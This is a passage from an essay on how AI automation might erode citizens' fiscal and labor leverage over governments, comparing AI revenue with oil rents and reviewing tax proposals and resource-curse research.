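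Pensioners are an imperfect test, though, because they paid taxes for decades and many voters think they earned their pensions. Today's workers, whom the state does need, also have reasons to defend pensions: they expect the same treatment when they retire, and many would have to support their parents if pensions disappeared. A population in which hardly anyone worked would have no such group of workers to defend its benefits.

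A more radical reply is that votes themselves are secure only while the state needs people in other ways. The law professor Holmes (2026), in *The AI curse*, argues that elites accepted democracy because they needed ordinary people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers. AI could undermine this bargain by making elites less dependent on ordinary people, even if people remained useful. Citizens can withhold labor, taxes and votes, but Holmes writes that this gives them leverage only over those who need these things.

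This argument is less convincing for votes than for labor. A politician needs votes as long as losing an election means leaving office. Losers leave partly because of habit and law, and partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers might not cooperate with someone who stayed on illegally. AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation such a person needs. Taxpayers' cooperation probably matters less than soldiers', because disobedient soldiers can end a coup within days, while a tax strike takes months to do damage.

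*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes civil society, the rule of law and organized political parties as a "protective belt" around democracy, but warns that how they work depends on who holds the underlying power. Writers disagree about how long institutions can survive once the state loses the dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) expects that once a country's output and military strength no longer depend on its population, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Even then, elites would have some reason to support a basic income as long as elections could remove them.

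Some kinds of dependence would also survive automation. Holmes recalls that rich people in industrial cities paid for sewers and clean water because disease spread to them from the poor. AI does not remove that reason unless the rich withdraw from everyone else, as Carvalho imagines. Data centers also need land, water, electricity and usually local permission. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area. Holmes sees this permission as one of the last things citizens can withhold, but he admits that a determined government could seize the land or override local planning rules.

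### A tax state with few taxpayers

A state funded by taxes on AI firms is still a tax state by Schumpeter's definition, because it takes part of what private firms earn. But it depends on a handful of companies, which can bargain in ways that millions of wage earners cannot, by threatening to invest elsewhere or report their profits abroad. Carvalho thinks they could also launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it access to essential AI. AI firms would then hold the power to strike that workers lost when AI replaced them.

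*When Capital Buys Intelligence* warns that governments may cater to AI firms to keep them profitable and paying taxes. The late medieval estates are a discouraging precedent. They bargained with the prince for themselves and not for the peasants, so paying taxes may bring representation only to those who pay.

Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025, and were five of the six largest recipients among public companies. These tax breaks do not prove that the companies have fiscal leverage, since Congress also grants tax breaks to encourage investment. But a government that gives up this revenue now may find it harder to claim later, when it depends more on these companies.

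Governments have power over AI firms too. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, mentions a recent case in which the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly. A few large firms are easier to watch and command than millions of taxpayers. It is hard to predict whether the firms would control the government or the reverse, but either way ordinary citizens would have little part in the bargaining.

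If the state owned the AI and lived on its earnings, it would resemble the old domain state. The princes had to turn to the estates for money when their own income fell short, but a state with a growing income from AI might never have to ask anyone. Goldscheid assumed that a state with its own capital would want to look after its people.

### Public ownership

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed the nearest modern equivalent of Goldscheid's plan, a tax that companies pay in shares. Senator Bernie Sanders turned the idea into a bill in June 2026. The bill would require AI companies with annual sales above $200 million to give half their stock to a public fund (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The fund could not sell the shares, but Congress could spend 5 percent of their average market value each year on payments to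 the public and on needs such as housing and health care. As under Goldscheid's levy, the government would pay nothing for the shares.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz value the stake at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each American. Paying that out would match Sanders's estimate of the initial dividend but leave almost nothing for housing or health care. The $350 billion is also only about a fifth of what payroll taxes bring in, so the government would still depend heavily on people's work. Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI firms make no profit.

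The fund's voting rights matter more for citizens' leverage than its income does. The president would appoint a seven-member board, with Senate confirmation. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), no more than four members could belong to one party. The fund's representatives on company boards could use their votes only for certain purposes, including worker welfare, public safety and fair competition. Sanders hopes they would block decisions likely to cause widespread job losses.

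Citizens exercise all of this control through elections. If elections still decide who governs, the fund gives voters a say they now lack in how companies are run. Otherwise, it gives whoever holds power both the income from AI and half the votes in the firms that make it. A public fund therefore can't replace the political power that citizens might lose when the state stops taxing their work. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's list of places that already have such funds. The list includes both Alaska and Abu Dhabi, which suggests that owning shares does not by itself make a government accountable.

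Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would give the government an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a government could still help its own companies with weaker safety rules or generous contracts. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and a congressional report warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

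President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have favored voluntary arrangements. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect these to produce non-voting shares or revenue-sharing contracts, which would give the public money but no say, and they add that a later administration could cancel the contracts. A later Congress could also repeal Sanders's law, but it would have to do so openly.

### Dividends and token taxes

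Cash payments from AI profits would protect people from poverty, but Holmes fears that a society living on stipends would be "richer in goods but poorer in standing". Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who depend on the government for their income lose their economic leverage over it, while the government gains leverage over them. They still recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue to redistribute money to people, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

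The leverage a government gains over its citizens depends on how it pays them. Officials can more easily threaten to withdraw a benefit they grant case by case than a dividend the law guarantees equally to everyone. Giving people their own shares would reduce that leverage further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested "universal capital accounts" as one option. Account holders would have income that did not depend on each year's budget, and the government could tax it, so they would become taxpayers again. But they would still have no labor to withhold, and a government that controlled the courts and police could confiscate the accounts.

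Token taxes would take money from the people who use AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax set as a percentage of what final consumers are billed for tokens. Cloud computing companies would check the amounts and report them to the government.

A consumption tax can keep millions of people contributing, but it preserves their fiscal leverage over the government only if they have income of their own. Suppose the government pays someone 100 and collects 20 when they spend it. That person pays tax but still costs the government 80, so the government would save money if they disappeared.

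Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But a government that depended on AI for revenue would have a strong incentive to tax it. It might lose the incentive to spend that revenue on its citizens, so early laws about spending would matter more than early taxes. A better reason to pass the taxes early is that AI firms may become powerful enough to block them.

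One American proposal does specify how the money would be spent. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that three House members want large AI companies to pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent, and the money would create jobs in construction, child care and care for the elderly. These jobs would preserve more of citizens' leverage than a stipend would, because workers who depended on public money could still strike and withhold work that other people need.

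Taxes on data centers have advanced further than taxes on tokens. In 2026, Virginia's legislature approved a tax on data centers' electricity use, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*. Data centers are hard to move, so their owners can't easily avoid such a tax. But the tax gives the state a financial reason to approve more data centers, even where the neighbors object.

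## Does the evidence show that taxation gives citizens power over the state?

Most of the evidence comes from oil states. Political scientists have compared many countries to see whether oil money makes governments less democratic, and a few researchers have run experiments on what people do when a government starts to tax them. Oil money seems to help dictators stay in power, but researchers have found it much harder to show that taxing people makes a government answer to them.

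### Oil and the survival of dictatorships

Michael Ross published the first cross-country statistical test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, in 2001. He scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997, and tested whether oil exports as a share of GDP predicted a country's score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was a long-standing OECD member. A country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait lost an estimated 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores also lowered scores, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

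Ross suggested three ways oil could have this effect, only the first of which involves taxes. A government with oil money can keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending. It can also pay for more soldiers and police. Finally, growth based on oil may not produce the educated, specialized workers who elsewhere organize and demand a say in government.

Oil countries also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as their colonial history. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself over time, a method known as fixed effects. Ross tried this too, and reported in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant.

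Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their challenge on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They gathered data going back to 1800 and asked, for instance, whether Venezuela became less democratic as it relied more on oil. Among 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals, they found that pattern in only eight. In 19 countries, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. When they pooled 163 countries, more oil was associated with slightly more democracy.

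Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The big oil change* using the same data. They pointed out that most of those two centuries contain no information about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry, mainly between 1973 and 1976, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

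From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only larger producers count as oil countries. Andersen and Ross also objected that comparing Venezuela with itself over time does not show how democratic it would have been without oil. Oil countries became a little more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more in that direction.

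The reply is convincing about the pattern since 1980. The harm to democracy remains with fixed effects and for any turning point between 1982 and 1990. The size of the effect is less certain. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person, one standard deviation, lowers democracy over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect begins in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross think even the larger figure is too low, because the average includes democracies, on which oil seems to have no effect, as well as dictatorships. They acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, although that too gave governments more money.

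### Taxes, or the money itself

Oil money could weaken citizens because they pay less tax, or because the ruler has more to spend on supporters and police. The difference matters for AI because a token tax that keeps everyone contributing might help if citizens lose power by paying less tax, but would make little difference if they lose it because the ruler has more money.

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, looked at taxes directly and tested two versions of the idea. In the first, people dislike taxes as such, so higher taxes should lead to democracy. In the second, they care about what they get for their money, so pressure for democracy should build when taxes rise relative to public services. Only the second fitted the data. A government that used AI revenue to provide good services while taxing its citizens lightly would therefore face little of this pressure, much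 like the well-run but unresponsive state that Kulveit and colleagues imagined.

Most studies measure how much oil a country produces, which is a poor guide to how much money its government gets. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used a new collection of government accounts that separates taxes from other revenue and counts taxes on oil production as oil revenue. They found that oil harms democracy mainly by changing where the government's revenue comes from, and that the harm builds up over a long time. Unlike Ross (2001), they found that the harm came mostly from oil rather than other minerals, because governments are better at turning oil wealth into revenue.

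The 2014 working paper of the same title covers about 155 countries from 1990 to 2010 and gives separate results for tax and non-tax revenue. Non-tax revenue averaged 22 percent of GDP in Nigeria and 1.5 percent in Senegal. An increase as large as the gap between them lowers a country's expected democracy score by 31 to 43 points out of 100 in the long run. The chance that a dictatorship becomes democratic falls from 4.2 percent when it has very little non-tax revenue to 1.6 percent when that revenue reaches 10 percent of GDP.

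Tax revenue had no consistent effect on democracy. Depending on the method, higher taxes were associated with more democracy, less democracy or neither. Democracies that taxed more were somewhat more likely to survive, but Prichard and colleagues call this finding tentative. Causation also seems to run the other way, with democracy helping governments collect taxes.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size, and the long-run figures need some caution. In one model, the gap between Nigeria and Senegal leads to a loss of about 5 points in the first year. The long-run total reaches 38 points because the model carries most of each year's loss over into the next, so a small error in that carryover changes the total a lot.

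The cross-country evidence supports the claim that money from outside the tax system helps rulers resist democracy. It gives much less support to the claim that taxes by themselves give citizens power. A tax on a few AI firms would count as tax revenue in such data, but its effect on a government might be closer to that of oil money.

European history is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the usual story, which Schumpeter's account of princes and estates resembles, rulers who needed money had to grant rights in return. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong, and that it depended on whether the ruler could make the most powerful people pay. If she is right, being able to tax the owners of AI may matter more for accountability than collecting a small tax from everyone else.

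### Asking people to pay

Experiments can isolate the effect of taxation better than comparisons between countries. The largest took place in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody paid property tax. In 2016 the provincial government randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods its tax collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house, asked for the tax and gave receipts. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), found that the visits raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent.

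To measure political participation, Weigel counted who attended town hall meetings with officials or put an evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. Doing either cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighborhoods, a 31 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 16 to 21 percent. The effect did not appear to fade over the months he measured it.

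People who paid were no more likely to participate than people who did not. People whom the collectors had registered were more likely to participate, including many who had not yet paid. At the meetings, most comments were demands for better services or a more open government in exchange for paying later. One resident complained about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This looks like bargaining, but some people who came had already paid and had no payment left to withhold. The campaign also persuaded people that the government was more capable than they had thought, which may have made participation seem more worthwhile.

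*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) compared taxes with windfalls, money a government receives without taxing its people. The study included 1,863 randomly chosen people in 93 villages of Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia, that relies largely on transfers from the central government. One group paid a simulated tax to the district and learned what share of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and learned what share came from windfalls. Afterward, everyone could send a postcard calling for better government, which measured whether they would act when it took a little effort.

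People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and less likely to support the incumbent, with a district election months away. They also felt more strongly that the budget belonged to them. But they showed little sign of becoming more active in politics generally, and people in the windfall group were no more tolerant of waste. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that in 2022 other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims. That confirms most of her calculations, but nobody has repeated the experiment with new participants.

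Both experiments measured what citizens did or wanted, not whether the government gave them anything in return. They also studied people whom a government had just begun to tax, or who imagined paying. AI would instead end a tax that people have paid all their working lives. Their habits of participation might outlast the tax, or might fade once it is gone.

The bargaining in Kananga also depended on how easily people could refuse to pay, and nearly nine in ten did refuse. Employees don't have that option when their employers withhold tax from their wages. If taxpayers' power comes from being able to refuse, most wage earners in rich countries have already lost much of it, and AI would take away less than the Congolese result suggests.

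### Why oil states differ

Governments with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, explains this by the kind of revolt that rulers feared. In the 1960s and 1970s, left-wing rebels in the Omani province of Dhofar tried to overthrow the monarchy. Sultan Qaboos, who took power in 1970, fought them and also spent oil money on schools, clinics and roads across the country. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family faced no comparable mass movement when oil money arrived in the 1990s. The family kept much of the money, and most people stayed poor even as the country became one of Africa's richest per person. Eibl and Hertog's statistical tests suggest that revolts lead rulers to provide more for their people only in oil-rich countries, and only when the rebels want to take over the central government.

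Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so fiscal leverage cannot explain why Omanis did better. Their welfare state shows that a government may invest in people who pay it almost nothing, if it fears them. But Omanis got schools and hospitals, not the power to remove the sultan. If AI made revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect, future rulers would have less reason to follow Oman's example.

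Latin America is another exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries there were more democratic than their neighbors, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize. Dunning argues that the rich in very unequal countries fear democracy because poor voters will tax them, and that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich. But if AI profits belonged to the rich, sharing them would mean taxing their owners, who would then have more reason to fear democracy.

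Established democracies have mostly escaped the harm from oil. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found this in *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (2019), and their result agrees with the studies that Andersen and Ross cite. Norway, the usual example, had been a democracy for generations when companies found oil there in 1969, with competent officials, strong unions and competitive elections. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the money, and successive governments have saved much of it in a public fund. Established democracies are not always safe, however. Venezuela had held competitive elections since 1958, but its democracy broke down after 1999, partly during a long oil boom. In the working paper by Prichard and colleagues, non-tax revenue has no clear effect on democracies in the main model but a harmful one when the data cover only central governments.

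Norway also never stopped taxing work, and taxes on wages and consumption still supply much of its revenue. Norway's case shows that a democracy can receive a large rent while continuing to tax its people, but AI could leave a government with little revenue besides rent.

Ross's estimates for richer countries have a similar limitation. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that yields $10 billion of oil a year. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* predicts that the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Most of this difference arises because the field makes up nearly 40 percent of the poorer economy and about 6 percent of the richer one. The calculation therefore gives little reason to think that wealth would protect a rich country in which AI produced most of the income.

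### From oil to AI

Rich democracies would start with advantages that most oil states lacked. Their citizens have parties, unions and courts through which they could defend what they have, and they would notice if public services declined. Few oil states had a broad tax on wages before the oil money came, so their people had little leverage as taxpayers to lose, and their history doesn't show what happens when a government loses an existing labor tax base.

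Governments that gain another source of revenue do not necessarily cut taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring districts in Indonesia after a 1999 reform gave some of them a share of natural resource revenue. The districts that received the revenue spent more but did not lower local taxes. A rich country with growing AI revenue might likewise keep taxing wages for as long as people earned them, in which case the danger would come later, when wages disappeared.

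AI firms also sell more of their output at home than most oil companies do. As long as their customers depend on household spending, a government that let its people become poor would reduce its own revenue. This advantage over oil shrinks as automated firms selling to one another make up more of the economy.

AI looks clearly worse than oil in its effect on workers' power, because oil states still need workers. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah of Iran's income, and he fled within months. If AI replaced workers throughout the economy, citizens would lose the power to strike along with their fiscal leverage.

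Oil did not clearly harm democracy while private companies kept most of the profits. The harm appeared after governments took them. AI profits are still mostly in private hands. A government that taxed them heavily, or took half the shares as Sanders proposes, would gain the money to support people without work, but also some of the independence that oil gave to dictators after 1973. Leaving the money with the companies would avoid that problem, but it would leave citizens without support and a few owners with enormous wealth. Norway took the money and stayed democratic, but its voters could already remove their government before the oil arrived.
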